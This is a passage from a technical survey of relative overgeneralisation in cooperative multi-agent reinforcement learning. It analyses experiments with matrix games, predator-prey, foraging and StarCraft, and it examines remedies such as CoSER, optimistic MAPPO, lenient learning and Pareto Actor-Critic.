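| IA2C, IPPO, MAA2C, MAPPO (each) | 175 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| MADDPG | 170 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| COMA | 185 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| IQL | 195 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| VDN, QMIX (each) | 175 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

All 20 runs of the standard actor-critic methods ended at the joint action worth 7. Following exact gradients from uniform play also leads there. Only one of the 30 policy gradient runs, a COMA run, was at the best joint action when its algorithm's average peaked. Papoudakis and colleagues found that COMA's advantage estimates vary widely, so this run may have reached the best joint action by luck. IQL, VDN and QMIX found the best joint action in four of their 15 runs, but six of the others earned only 5 per play.

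### Later algorithms with the same scores

*Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested newer algorithms on the same games, again with 25 plays per episode. The paper describes its agents as having separate policy networks, yet MAPPO earned exactly the same returns as it had with a shared network: 175 in the climbing game, 250 in the penalty game at k = 0, and 50 at k = −25 and every harsher penalty. This is further evidence that sharing a network was not the cause.

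They also tested HAPPO and HATRPO, in which agents update one after another and each accounts for the updates its partners have just made. Both scored the same as MAPPO in the penalty game. In the climbing game, HAPPO also earned 175, but HATRPO earned only 150, or 6 per play. That is the reward for (a2, b1), the joint action that Claus and Boutilier's learners played just before they moved to (a1, b1). The 6 could also be the average of runs that ended at 5 and runs that ended at 7.

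In theory, HATRPO's updates are guaranteed not to lower the team's expected reward. This doesn't help in the climbing game, where the expected reward dips on the way from the joint action worth 7 to the one worth 11. A method that takes small steps and never lowers the expected reward has to stay at 7.

Zhao and colleagues also calculated updates directly from the climbing game's payoff table, without sampling any plays. Two agents that began with uniform policies settled on the joint action worth 7 within ten updates, so random sampling did not cause that failure.

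Researchers still use these games as hard tests. *QSIM* (2026) uses the climbing game to test whether algorithms can escape local optima, and notes that many get stuck at safer joint actions. Algorithms designed for this failure, such as Pareto Actor-Critic and Zhao and colleagues' optimistic version of MAPPO, change the update.

### More exploration does not help

Zhao and colleagues used two general exploration methods to test whether agents settle on a poor joint action because they explore too little. Noisy-advantage MAPPO adds random noise to the estimated advantages. MAVEN, which learns action values, coordinates the agents' exploration through a hidden variable that shifts all their behaviour together. Agents trained with either method scored 175 in the climbing game, 250 in the penalty game at k = 0, and 50 at each of the harsher penalties.

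Zhao and colleagues point out that such methods favour states and actions that agents have not yet seen. In the climbing game, however, two agents that play at random choose the best joint action once in every nine plays on average, or almost three times per episode, so they see its reward of 11 many times. They see −30 twice as often, and each agent averages these rewards together.

Zero-mean noise does not change the expected gradient, so it can help the agents escape the suboptimal joint action only by chance. Making both agents' choices more random can make the problem worse, because an agent's part of the best joint action earns a high reward only if its partner reliably plays the other part.

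### When the true gradient is right but the sample is wrong

In all the failures so far, the true gradient from uniform play points away from the best joint action. Corrado and Hanna (2025), in *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies*, showed that agents can also fail when the true gradient points towards it. Their example is a no-conflict game with these rewards, agent 1's first:

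| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 12, 12 | 0, 6 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both agents choose at random, A averages 6 and B averages 4, so the true gradient moves both towards A and the best joint action. But suppose they play only four times before updating, and the choices fall like this:

| Play | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1's reward | Agent 2's reward |
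|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | B | A | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | A | B | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | B | A | 6 | 0 |

In this batch, each agent earned 0 whenever it played A and 6 whenever it played B, so both agents become more likely to play B. Each agent's actions matched its own policy exactly, with two As and two Bs, but the agents never chose the same action, which they should have done in half of the plays on average. Corrado and Hanna call this joint sampling error. With two arithmetic slips in the paper corrected, the estimated gradient is three times as large as the true one and has the opposite sign.

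Small batches often push both agents towards B. A batch of four plays has 256 equally likely outcomes. If each agent subtracts its true average reward of 5, 40 of these outcomes (16%) push both agents towards B. Each agent's estimate points towards B 26% of the time with four plays, about 14% with 20 plays and about 1% with 100.

The agents can recover from a single bad update, because A remains the better action as long as the partner plays it more than a quarter of the time. Errors have to push the probability of A from one half to below one quarter before the true gradient also lowers it. This is more likely if the agents take large steps after small batches. Corrado and Hanna used 20 plays per batch for games with two actions and 45 for games with three.

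### Choosing joint actions to correct the sample

Collecting more data reduces joint sampling error, but slowly. Corrado and Hanna's method, Cooperative Sampling Error Reduction (CoSER), makes the batch more representative of the agents' joint policy. During training, a central policy that starts out identical to the joint policy chooses all agents' actions together. After each play, CoSER raises the probability of joint actions that have appeared too rarely in the batch and lowers the probability of those that have appeared too often. The agents then update their own policies from the finished batch as usual, and after training they act without the central policy.

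In the example above, CoSER would steer the next four plays towards two of (A, A) and two of (B, B). The eight plays would then contain each joint action twice, as the agents' policies imply. In an idealised version that always picks the most under-sampled joint action, the mismatch between the batch and the intended distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/m² after m visits to a state, compared with 1/m under ordinary sampling.

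The agents can't achieve this by correcting their samples separately. Suppose agent 1 starts with A and agent 2 with B, and each then always plays whichever action it has used too little. Agent 1 switches to B and agent 2 to A, then both switch back, and the cycle repeats. Each agent's record stays balanced, but the two never choose the same action. Corrado and Hanna used a method of this kind, MA-PROPS, as a baseline, and it did not make training more reliable in nearly all of their games.

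The experiments trained agents with MAPPO, using 100 seeds per game, and measured how often the agents reached an optimal joint policy. CoSER raised the success rate by 10 to 20 percentage points over ordinary sampling in the games where ordinary sampling often failed. These included the climbing and penalty games, where only CoSER succeeded consistently. In three small grid environments, where two agents must complete a task together, the gains were 10, 15 and 19 points.

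Corrado and Hanna softened the penalties in the original climbing and penalty games so that the true gradient from uniform play would point towards the best joint action. In the penalty game, they set k to −7, just above the threshold of −8 for this. At k = −25 or below, a perfectly representative batch would only help the agents estimate more accurately a gradient that points the wrong way.

The choice of −7 also makes the difference between the actions' average payoffs small relative to the sampling error. Against a random partner, an outer action averages 1 and the middle action two thirds, a gap of one third. In a batch of 45 plays, an agent tries each action about 15 times, so the average for an outer action has a standard error of about 1.8, and a given outer action looks worse than the middle one about 43% of the time. The success rates in these experiments show that joint sampling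 error can cause failure by itself, but it would cause fewer failures in a game with a wider gap.

CoSER also becomes harder to use as teams grow, because the central policy needs a probability for every joint action. CoSER helps little when batches are so small that agents rarely return to similar states, because it can correct the sample for a state only when the agents visit it again.

### Noisy gradients with four agents

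An earlier experiment had linked noisy gradients to poor coordination. In *Coordinated Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2021) extended the penalty game to four agents with nine actions each. The team earns 50 if all four choose the same action, −50 if exactly three do, and −40 otherwise. Their algorithm, CoPPO, earned more on average over 100 runs of 10,000 plays than MAPPO, COMA and DOP. Its gradient estimates also varied the least.

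CoPPO changes how strongly agents react to a failed attempt to coordinate. Suppose three agents choose the same action and the fourth chooses another. The penalty pushes the three away from their shared action, even though the joint action was nearly right. PPO scales each agent's update by the ratio of the new probability of its chosen action to the old one. CoPPO also multiplies the update by the partners' ratios. As the fourth agent becomes less likely to repeat its choice, its ratio falls below 1. This reduces the penalty's effect on the other agents' updates, so they move away from their shared action more slowly.

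Multiplying ratios also creates noise, and the variance of the product grows exponentially with the number of agents. Each ratio averages 1 under the old policy, so the product of n independent ratios with variance v has variance (1 + v)ⁿ − 1. With v at 0.1, that is 0.33 for three partners and 1.36 for nine. Wu and colleagues infer the exponential growth from a proof that the variance of the product is at least the product of the individual variances. That inequality alone doesn't show it, because the lower bound shrinks with each added agent if the individual variances are below 1. CoPPO limits the variance by keeping the partners' combined ratio within 10% of 1.

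When Wu and colleagues removed this limit, the gradients varied more, and a moderate limit gave the best rewards. This supports their view that less noise helps. The comparison with other algorithms is weaker evidence, because agents that have already settled on an action produce less varied gradients, so CoPPO's low variance may partly result from its success.

The game also mixes two causes of failure, noise and a misleading gradient. Suppose each of an agent's three partners favours the same action and spreads its remaining choices evenly over the other eight. The agent gains by joining them only if each partner chooses that action more than about 20% of the time. Under uniform play each action has a probability of 11%, so if all four agents begin to lean slightly towards one action, the true gradient pushes them back. Corrado and Hanna's softened games separate the two causes more cleanly.

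### What a payoff table can establish

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls a set of three such games, including the climbing and penalty games, a "controlled yet diverse testbed".

Matrix games allow controlled experiments. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* uses payoff tables that differ in structure and difficulty, and a researcher can go further by changing only one number in a table. When Papoudakis and colleagues lowered the penalty k from 0 to −25, the reward per play fell from 10 to 2, although the agents, the network and the best joint actions stayed the same. This is strong evidence that the penalty caused the failure.

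Researchers chose the climbing and penalty games for their difficulty, so results from them can't establish how common the failure is elsewhere. Corrado and Hanna also tested all 21 structurally distinct no-conflict games with two agents and two actions each, after raising the best reward in nine of them. With ordinary sampling, agents succeeded in at least 95% of runs in 18 of the games. Corrado and Hanna note that Christianos and colleagues found in 2022 that similar algorithms struggle only in the other three. These counts are little guide to practical tasks, which may resemble some types of game far more often than others.

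Matrix games also leave out the sequence of moves that usually comes before an attempt at a joint action. In the three-state problem from Zhang and colleagues, for example, an agent first has to give up a safe reward and wait for its partner. Agents that play a matrix game at random regularly find the best joint action, but in a larger environment they may have to walk to the same place and act at the same moment to see its reward even once.

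## Experiments in simulated environments

In environments with many states, neural networks have to generalise across states and agents often see only part of the current state, so a poor result can have many causes besides relative overgeneralisation. The clearest evidence for relative overgeneralisation comes from hunting games in which researchers changed only the penalty for a failed catch.

### Predator-prey

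In *Deep Coordination Graphs*, Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2019) placed eight agents and eight randomly moving prey on a 10 × 10 grid. At each step, an agent can move, stay still or try to catch a prey next to it. If two agents beside the same prey try to catch it at the same time, the team earns a reward of 10, and the prey and both catchers leave the grid. If one agent tries alone, the team receives a penalty p. Each agent sees only the 5 × 5 area around it.

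The algorithms in this experiment all learn action values and don't use policy gradients. VDN adds up values for individual agents' actions, and deep coordination graphs (DCG) also include a value for each pair of actions by two agents. Without those pairwise values, DCG is the same as VDN, so the two differ in very little else.

With no penalty, VDN did as well as DCG. As the penalty grew, VDN's eight runs became less consistent, and at −1.5 it failed completely, while DCG still reached the best possible return. At −2, QMIX and independent Q-learning also ended with a return of 0, which a team earns if no agent tries to catch prey. *Greedy-based Value Representation for Optimal Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this behaviour in a similar game, where the agents learn to keep away from the prey.

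A rough calculation shows how such a small penalty can have this effect. Suppose an agent stands beside a prey, and let c be the chance that another agent is beside the same prey and tries to catch it. Ignoring later steps, trying is better than waiting only if c is above P/(10 + 2P), where P is the size of the penalty. If the agents wander at random, another agent is beside the same prey about one time in five, and it tries to catch the prey in about one in five of those cases, so c is about 4%. Trying is then worse than waiting on average once the penalty exceeds about 0.4.

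An agent that takes its partner's position into account could still gain from trying at p = −2. When a partner is already beside the prey and acts at random, c is about 20%, which is above the 14% threshold. The agent can always see such a partner. But early in training, the network has not yet learned to act differently when a partner is beside the prey, and by the time it has, the partner may have stopped trying.

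In *CURO*, Shi, Liu and Peng (2022) kept the penalty at −2 in nearly the same game. QMIX again failed to earn any positive return, and so did QPLEX, although QPLEX's network can represent any set of joint action values. WQMIX, which gives more weight to good joint actions during learning, solved the task. QPLEX may not have learned the values its network could represent. In the larger matrix games of *Greedy-based Value Representation for Optimal Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, QPLEX's errors did not shrink during training.

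QMIX also solved the hunting game when Shi and colleagues first trained it without the penalty. Its network could therefore represent a good joint policy, so the failure came from learning.

Shi and colleagues then made the game harder, with 16 agents and 16 prey on a 16 × 16 grid and at least three agents needed for each catch, and kept the penalty at −2. QMIX, QPLEX and WQMIX all failed. Shi and colleagues attribute this to stronger relative overgeneralisation, but three agents exploring at random also meet beside the same prey much less often than two do. They also attribute much of the failure to the algorithms' simple random exploration.

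Their experiments in StarCraft, a combat game, come closer to isolating the penalty's effect. The standard reward gives agents points for damaging and killing enemy units and does not penalize their own losses. QMIX can win on almost all the standard maps with this reward. When losses were penalized as much as kills were rewarded, QMIX and QPLEX learned nothing useful on any of four maps, and WQMIX succeeded on one. When training started without the penalty, QMIX won nearly every battle on all four.

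Even a well-coordinated army loses some units, however, so the penalty for losses is not purely a miscoordination penalty. Agents can avoid these losses by staying away from the enemy, much as hunters can avoid penalties by staying away from prey.

### Policy gradients in the same kind of game

*Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) trained agents with PPO in a similar predator-prey game and varied the penalty the team received whenever an agent tried to catch a prey alone. The team also earned 10 per catch and lost 0.1 per step. One baseline gave each agent only its local observations, and another gave every agent the whole team's observations. Both used a centralised critic.

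Without a penalty, the two baselines reached similar returns. Once there was a penalty, the agents with local observations learned more slowly and ended below the best return, while the agents with everyone's observations failed to earn a positive return. Li and colleagues attribute the second result to the size of the combined observation and the network's poor use of it. This problem is different from relative overgeneralisation, and it had little effect on returns when there was no penalty.

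The paper's own method, DICG, learns which agents should pay attention to one another. In one version, the agents use this information when they act, while in another only the critic uses it and the agents still act on their own observations. DICG was the only method to reach the best return quickly and reliably as the penalty grew.

A better critic does not change the true gradient. If the critic-only version succeeds where ordinary PPO fails, then ordinary PPO's failure would be at least partly due to noise or errors in its critic, and not only to a true gradient that points in the wrong direction.

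Other tests of policy gradients are harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues trained HAPPO and HATRPO in Multi-Agent MuJoCo, where several agents each control some joints of one simulated robot. The robot gains reward for moving forward and receives a penalty for moving backward. The researchers multiplied this penalty by 30 in three tasks and by 100 in a fourth. HATRPO did far worse when it trained with the full penalty from the start than when it began with milder penalties. The difference was smaller for HAPPO.

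A single controller for the whole robot might also learn to stand still if the penalty for moving backward became 30 times as large. To show that the agents' separate policies caused the problem, one would have to train such a controller with the same rewards and find that it did better.

*PAC* (2022) compares algorithms in predator-prey games with no penalty and with a penalty of 2. Policy-based methods lagged behind the best value-based ones. The paper suggests two possible reasons, relative overgeneralisation and a poor representation of the joint policy, but comparing different algorithms cannot show which is responsible.

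### Foraging and pushing a boulder

Christianos and colleagues tested policy gradients in two other games with a common reward. Their agents had separate networks, so parameter sharing could not have caused a failure.

In level-based foraging, agents move around a grid and try to collect food. Each agent and each food item has a level, and agents can collect an item only if their levels add up to at least the item's level. The team earned 1 for collecting the food and lost 0.6 for each failed attempt. When there were two agents and the task always required both, none of the seven baselines, including MAPPO and MAA2C, earned a return clearly above zero.

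The same threshold formula helps explain this result. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.6, an agent beside the food gains from trying to collect it only if its partner tries more than 27% of the time. A partner that picks at random among four moves and a collection attempt tries only 20% of the time. The first gradient step therefore discourages collecting even when both agents are already in position.

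When there were three agents, some food required only two of them. MAPPO earned about 0.6 in this setting, and Christianos and colleagues infer that it failed on the food that required all three.

Standard policy-gradient methods do well at foraging without the penalty. In *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026), two agents had to cooperate to collect food on an 8 × 8 grid. MAPPO and IPPO earned at least 0.98 out of 1 even when the agents could see only part of the grid. That game had two food items and lasted up to 50 steps, while Christianos and colleagues used one item and 25 steps, so the penalty was not the only difference. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the need to act together, or a partial view of the grid, was enough to make these algorithms fail.

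In the boulder-pushing game, two agents must stand in the right places and push in the same direction. The team earns 0.1 each time the boulder moves, loses 0.1 when one agent pushes alone and earns 1 for getting the boulder to the edge of the grid. The best joint policy earns 1.35 on average. VDN and QMIX learned to finish the task but kept making mistakes that lowered their returns, and no baseline matched Christianos and colleagues' algorithm, Pareto Actor-Critic. Even that algorithm had negative returns for the first half of training.

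This game is easier to learn backwards, starting from the last push. Counting only the immediate reward, an agent gains from an ordinary push if its partner pushes more than 33% of the time, but a partner choosing randomly among four moves pushes only 25% of the time. The additional reward of 1 for the last push lowers the threshold for gaining to 8%. The agents can therefore learn the last push first, which then makes the push before it more valuable.

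### Games with separate rewards

Tang and colleagues found similar behaviour with PPO in games where each agent receives its own reward. In Monster-Hunt, two agents share a 5 × 5 grid with two apples and a monster that moves towards the nearest agent. Each agent earns 5 if the two catch the monster together, loses 2 if it meets the monster alone and earns 2 for eating an apple. An agent that had to choose between the monster and an apple would earn more on average from the monster only if its partner joined in more than 57% of the time.

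Standard PPO did not find the best strategy, in which the agents meet and then approach the monster together. Exploration bonuses and training many policies in parallel did not produce it either. Giving both agents the sum of their rewards also failed, even though this lowers the threshold in the simplified choice from 57% to 29%. The summed-reward result is the most relevant of these to common-reward games.

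In Escalation, another of their games, the penalty grows as cooperation continues. Two agents each receive a reward of 1 when they step onto a lit square together, and a neighbouring square then lights up. If only one agent steps onto the next square, it loses 0.9 times the number of consecutive steps on which they have cooperated. After one such step, following the light has a positive expected immediate reward only if the partner follows more than 47% of the time. After ten, the partner must follow more than 90% of the time. Leaving together after any number of steps is a Nash equilibrium, so agents can settle on stopping early.

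Tang and colleagues also used a two-player version of Agar.io, a game in which cells grow by eating smaller ones. Players can hunt small computer-controlled cells more efficiently together, but the larger player can eat its partner. In the standard setting, a player loses reward when it loses mass. The aggressive setting removes that penalty. The table gives averages over three seeds. The last column shows results for policies first trained with altered rewards.

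| | Parallel PPO runs | PPO with an exploration bonus | Trained first with altered rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard setting: reward | 3.8 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Standard setting: joint hunts per episode | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Aggressive setting: reward | 3.3 | 3.2 | 8.9 |
| Aggressive setting: joint hunts per episode | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

In the aggressive setting, the baselines never learned to hunt together. The standard setting gives much weaker support for the claim that policy gradients always end in the safe equilibrium, because the parallel runs produced almost as many joint hunts as the best method. In both settings, a player can gain at its partner's expense, so avoiding cooperation is a reasonable response to the incentives as well as a possible learning failure.

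*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* studies an even stronger conflict of interest. In its experiments, 900 agents on a grid share one Q-network, and each plays the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Cooperation fell when the agents explored more during training and when the payoffs favoured defection more strongly. The paper attributes the decline to the shared network, which increasingly failed to distinguish the values of cooperating and defecting.

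In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each agent earns more by defecting, whatever its neighbours do. Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium, so a decline in cooperation does not show that agents missed a better equilibrium. The evidence against sharing a single network is also mixed. Splitting the agents among ten networks made the results less sensitive to strong exploration, but it led to much less cooperation overall. The researchers used a cooperation rate of 55% to locate the point of collapse for the single network, and only 15% for the ten.

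### A penalty that improved coordination

A penalty for failed coordination doesn't always make agents avoid cooperating. Cardei and colleagues built a game in which five agents divide 12 tasks among themselves. If several agents pick the same task, the closest one keeps it and the others lose a turn. The researchers trained three value-based algorithms on a team reward, with and without an extra penalty of 1 for each agent that lost its turn.

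| Algorithm | Fall in conflict rate with the penalty | Conflicts per decision opportunity afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| FDQN | 22.4% | 0.08 |
| QMIX | 11.7% | 0.12 |
| IQL | 3.8% | 0.23 |

Task return, excluding the new penalty, changed by less than 0.4% for every algorithm. An agent that lost a conflict wasted only one turn, so having fewer conflicts made little difference to how quickly the team finished.

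The penalty could help here because the game did not let agents idle while tasks were available, so they could avoid a conflict only by choosing a different task. In predator-prey and foraging, by contrast, an agent can avoid the penalty by never attempting the task. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) reports a related tendency for agents to take a non-cooperative option whenever one remains open.

### Finding the cause of a low return

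A team can earn a low return even when there is no penalty for failed coordination. Cardei and colleagues trained four robots to deliver shelves in a simulated warehouse that had no such penalty. Robots trained with MAPPO made only 0.12 deliveries per episode, while those trained with IPPO made 2.7. The MAPPO robots also got in one another's way less often, apparently because they did so little useful work. A low return and few collisions are therefore not enough to show that a team has learned to play safe.

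Weak exploration can produce the same result. Ten agents on a 20 × 20 grid have about 10²⁶ possible arrangements, and if each agent has four actions, there are over a million joint actions in each arrangement. Christianos and colleagues point out that agents may never find the few joint actions that succeed, so the researchers tested larger teams only on tasks that gave the agents more guidance.

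Crowding can also make the cause of a coordination failure hard to identify. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, agents with a shared Q-network had to reach a single goal. The share of episodes in which they all arrived fell towards zero as the grid became more crowded, although the only penalties were a small deduction per step and the delay. Part of the decline may come from the stopping rule, which ended an episode once the total reward reached 0.8 per agent. In a large team, this could happen before the last agents arrived.

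Limited observation can also lower returns. Böhmer and colleagues tested this with a second hunting game, in which one agent could catch a prey alone. At each step, a coin toss decided whether a catch gave a reward of 1 or −1, and only agents near one corner could see the result. VDN, QMIX and independent Q-learning learned to herd prey towards that corner, which earned much less than having one agent watch the corner while the others hunted. That better strategy required agents to use what others saw, so these methods could not have reached it even with perfect learning.

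As in the matrix games, the best test of the penalty's role is to change only the penalty. The table compares the main experiments by this standard.

| Experiment | Common reward | Policy gradient | Varied only the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Böhmer and colleagues, predator-prey | yes | no | yes |
| Li and colleagues, predator-prey | yes | yes | yes |
| Shi and colleagues, predator-prey | yes | no | no |
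| Shi and colleagues, StarCraft | yes | no | yes |
| Shi and colleagues, robots | yes | yes | no |
| Christianos and colleagues, foraging and boulder | yes | some baselines | no |
| Tang and colleagues, Monster-Hunt | one baseline | yes | no |
| *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* | no | no | no |
| Cardei and colleagues, task allocation | yes | no | yes |

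Only the predator-prey experiment by Li and colleagues meets all three conditions, and it used five runs per setting. The value-based results support the same general explanation, since those algorithms also average over what partners do, but these results can't show how often policy gradient methods fail.

Even this design leaves some doubt about the cause, because a penalty can affect learning in several ways. Agents that receive a few early penalties stop trying to cooperate, so they have fewer successes and the critic has less data on cooperation. Larger penalties also make returns more variable, which adds noise to the gradient.

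A remedy's success also does not establish the cause of a failure. In *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a method designed for this failure outperformed every baseline in a predator-prey game with a reward of 10 for reaching the prey and no penalty. The method must have helped at least partly with something else in that game.

Studies also disagree about whether relative overgeneralisation occurs in StarCraft. On each of three maps, at least one version of DICG won more often than PPO with local observations, and Li and colleagues credit the method with preventing relative overgeneralisation. Böhmer and colleagues found that adding pairwise values made little difference on almost all the StarCraft maps they tested, and concluded that the standard version of the benchmark probably does not have the problem. Their test is stronger because adding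 pairwise values had already worked in predator-prey, where a penalty caused VDN to fail.

A more direct check would be to freeze the agents' policies at several points in training and estimate the gradient from a very large number of episodes. If following that gradient would still make the agents less likely to try to cooperate, better sampling would not solve the problem. If it would make them more likely to try, the fault would lie in the smaller batches or the critic used during training.

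## Tests of optimistic learning

When an attempt at the best joint action fails because a partner did something else, an ordinary learner still lowers its estimate of its own action. Optimistic learning discounts or ignores bad outcomes that a partner may have caused. Partners act almost at random early in training, so their early mistakes are a poor guide to what an action will be worth once their behavior has settled.

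In the climbing game, a0 averages −6.33 against a random partner, while a2 averages 3.67. If A instead ranks its actions by their best outcomes, a0 is worth 11, a1 7 and a2 6. Ranked the same way, B's actions are worth 11, 7 and 5, so both agents prefer their part of the best joint action. A can find the best outcome quickly, since five tries of a0 against a random partner include the reward of 11 about 87% of the time.

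### Three rules for learning values

The early optimistic methods were versions of Q-learning. In a one-state game, ordinary Q-learning moves the value of an action a fraction α of the way towards each new reward r:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)].

Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced distributed Q-learning, in which a value can never fall:

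Q(a) ← max(Q(a), r).

Once A has received 11 for a0, later rewards of −30 do not lower a0's value. In games with many states, r becomes the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The rule finds the best joint policy when rewards and transitions are deterministic, but this depends on the starting values. If Q(a) starts above every reward the action can give, it stays there and the agent learns nothing. Wei and Luke therefore recommend setting the starting values of optimistic learners to the lowest possible reward.

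Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat proposed hysteretic Q-learning in 2007. It lowers value estimates more slowly than it raises them, using a learning rate α when the reward r is above the estimate Q(a) and a smaller rate β when r is below it. Setting β = α gives ordinary Q-learning, and with β = 0 the estimates never fall.

In the climbing game, β must be less than a seventh of α for A to prefer a0 when its partner keeps playing at random. Against such a partner, each action's value settles where the upward and downward updates balance. If β is a tenth of α, A's values settle near 6.7, 3.3 and 5.4, and B's near 6.7, 4.8 and 4.2, so both agents favour the best joint action.

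In lenient learning, tolerance for bad outcomes fades with experience. Panait and colleagues gave each action a temperature T, which falls a little every time the agent uses that action. In Wei and Luke's version, an agent that receives a reward below Q(a) ignores it with probability

e^(−1/(LT)),

where L sets how long the leniency lasts. T starts at 50 and shrinks by 0.5% with each use. With L = 1, an agent at first ignores 98% of low rewards for an action. After 780 uses it ignores 37%, and after 1,100 uses fewer than 1%. The agent thus begins by learning from the best outcomes and ends by learning from the average. Because each action has its own temperature, an action that the agent has rarely tried still gets the benefit of the doubt.

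Wei and Luke ran each method 10,000 times on the climbing game. Ordinary Q-learning found the best joint action in 17% of runs, and each of the three optimistic methods found it in at least 99.9%.

### Optimistic MAPPO

Zhao and colleagues applied the same idea to policy gradients in 2024. In MAPPO, a negative advantage A, meaning that a play went worse than the critic expected, makes the chosen action less likely. Zhao and colleagues replace every negative advantage with zero, so A⁺ = max(A, 0), and each agent then maximises the average over its plays of

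min(ρA⁺, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A⁺).

Here ρ is PPO's ratio of the chosen action's new probability to its old one, and the clip function keeps it within ε of 1. The critic still learns ordinary expected returns. An action can become less likely, but only because others have become more likely.

A more general version uses max(cA, A), with c between 0 and 1. Setting c to 0 removes negative advantages, and setting it to 1 gives MAPPO.

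Optimistic MAPPO scored 275 per episode in the climbing game and 250 in the penalty game at all five penalties from 0 to −100. These are the highest possible scores, and ordinary MAPPO had reached the maximum only in the penalty game with a penalty of 0.

Clipping does not fully explain these scores. When agents play uniformly in the climbing game, the expected reward is −3.44, and removing negative advantages before averaging has the following effect.

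| Action | Average advantage | Average after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| a0 | −2.9 | 6.0 |
| a1 | −4.2 | 4.6 |
| a2 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| b0 | −2.9 | 6.0 |
| b1 | −2.2 | 6.6 |
| b2 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

Clipping removes most of the disadvantage of a0 and b0, but a2 and b1 still have the highest averages. Agents that follow exact clipped gradients from this point, with an accurate critic, again end at (a1, b1) with a reward of 7. If the critic's estimate were above 2 instead of −3.44, a0 and b0 would have the highest averages. The full algorithm's success therefore probably also depends on other factors, such as PPO's limit on each update or errors in the learned critic.

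Zhao and colleagues prove that the best policy is a fixed point of the clipped update, so agents that reach it stay there. The joint action (a1, b1), with a payoff of 7, is also a fixed point. If both agents play their first action 1% of the time and their second action otherwise, the average advantage after clipping is 0.05 for a0 and 0.72 for a1, so the update still pushes A back towards a1. Optimistic MAPPO therefore has to keep the agents from settling on (a1, b1), because it can't easily move them away afterwards.

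### Optimistic MAPPO in larger tasks

Zhao and colleagues report that optimistic MAPPO beat strong baselines on 13 of the 19 tasks and matched them on the rest. The most direct test of the penalty was a box-pushing game in which agents lose reward if they don't push at the same time. MAPPO earned 0, and optimistic MAPPO earned the maximum of 1.6.

Most of the other tasks use the simulated robots of Multi-Agent MuJoCo. Optimistic MAPPO learned more slowly than the baselines at first, then usually overtook them. Zhao and colleagues attribute the slow start to discarding data from plays with negative advantages. When 17 agents had to make a humanoid robot stand up, the baselines' returns fluctuated during training, while optimistic MAPPO's rose much more steadily.

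To find out how much optimism the agents needed, the researchers set c to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on two tasks. On a running robot with six agents, returns improved steadily as c fell. In one layout of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup, agents did as well with c = 0.8 as with full optimism.

The Overcooked result is hard to interpret. In that layout, agents trained with HAPPO left all deliveries to one cook, while optimistic agents learned to circle through the kitchen and share the work. Zhao and colleagues "speculate" that subtle relative overgeneralisation caused the difference, but the game has no explicit penalty whose size they could vary. Unlike the HAPPO agents, the optimistic agents also shared a policy network in Overcooked. Ordinary MAPPO is the fairer comparison because its agents also shared one, but its results varied widely between runs.

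Removing negative advantages can also help when there are no partners. Zhao and colleagues cite PPO-CMA, a single-agent method that clips or reverses negative advantages so that the agent doesn't stop exploring too early. The gains on MuJoCo may also come partly from longer exploration, not only from optimism about partners. Training one controller for the whole robot, with and without clipping, would help to separate the two explanations.

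Optimism worked less well in deep Q-learning. When Zhao and colleagues trained hysteretic Q-networks on Overcooked, the most optimistic setting produced the highest value estimates and the worst play. A Q-network learns partly from its own estimates of later states, so optimistic errors feed into further estimates. Optimistic MAPPO avoids much of this problem because its critic isn't optimistic.

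### Pareto Actor-Critic

In 2022, Christianos and colleagues changed the gradient more radically with Pareto Actor-Critic, in which each agent assumes that its partners will choose the actions that best complement its own. This assumption makes sense in no-conflict games, because any joint policy that is best for one agent is best for all.

Let b stand for the combined actions of an agent's partners. In one state, the ordinary gradient for agent i is

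Σₐ ∇πᵢ(a) Σ_b π₋ᵢ(b) Qᵢ(a, b),

where π₋ᵢ(b) is the probability that the partners play b. Pareto Actor-Critic replaces the average over b with a maximum:

Σₐ ∇πᵢ(a) max_b Qᵢ(a, b).

The agents still gather experience by playing their actual policies. A centralised critic learns Qᵢ(a, b) from this experience and then supplies the maximum.

In the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0, a hunter facing a random partner expects (4 + 0)/2 = 2 from hunting the stag and (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 from playing safe, so the ordinary gradient favours playing safe. Under the modified gradient, the two values are 4 and 3 whatever the partner does.

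The modified gradient can also lead agents out of a bad equilibrium, which clipping does not reliably do. At (a1, b1) in the climbing game, a0 counts as 11 and a1 as 7 even if B almost never plays b0. If the critic is accurate, each agent faces fixed action values, like a single learner. The theorem of Mei and colleagues for single softmax learners then applies, so an agent with one best action converges to it from any starting policy. However, the critic can learn the reward of 11 only if the agents have played (a0, b0) at least occasionally.

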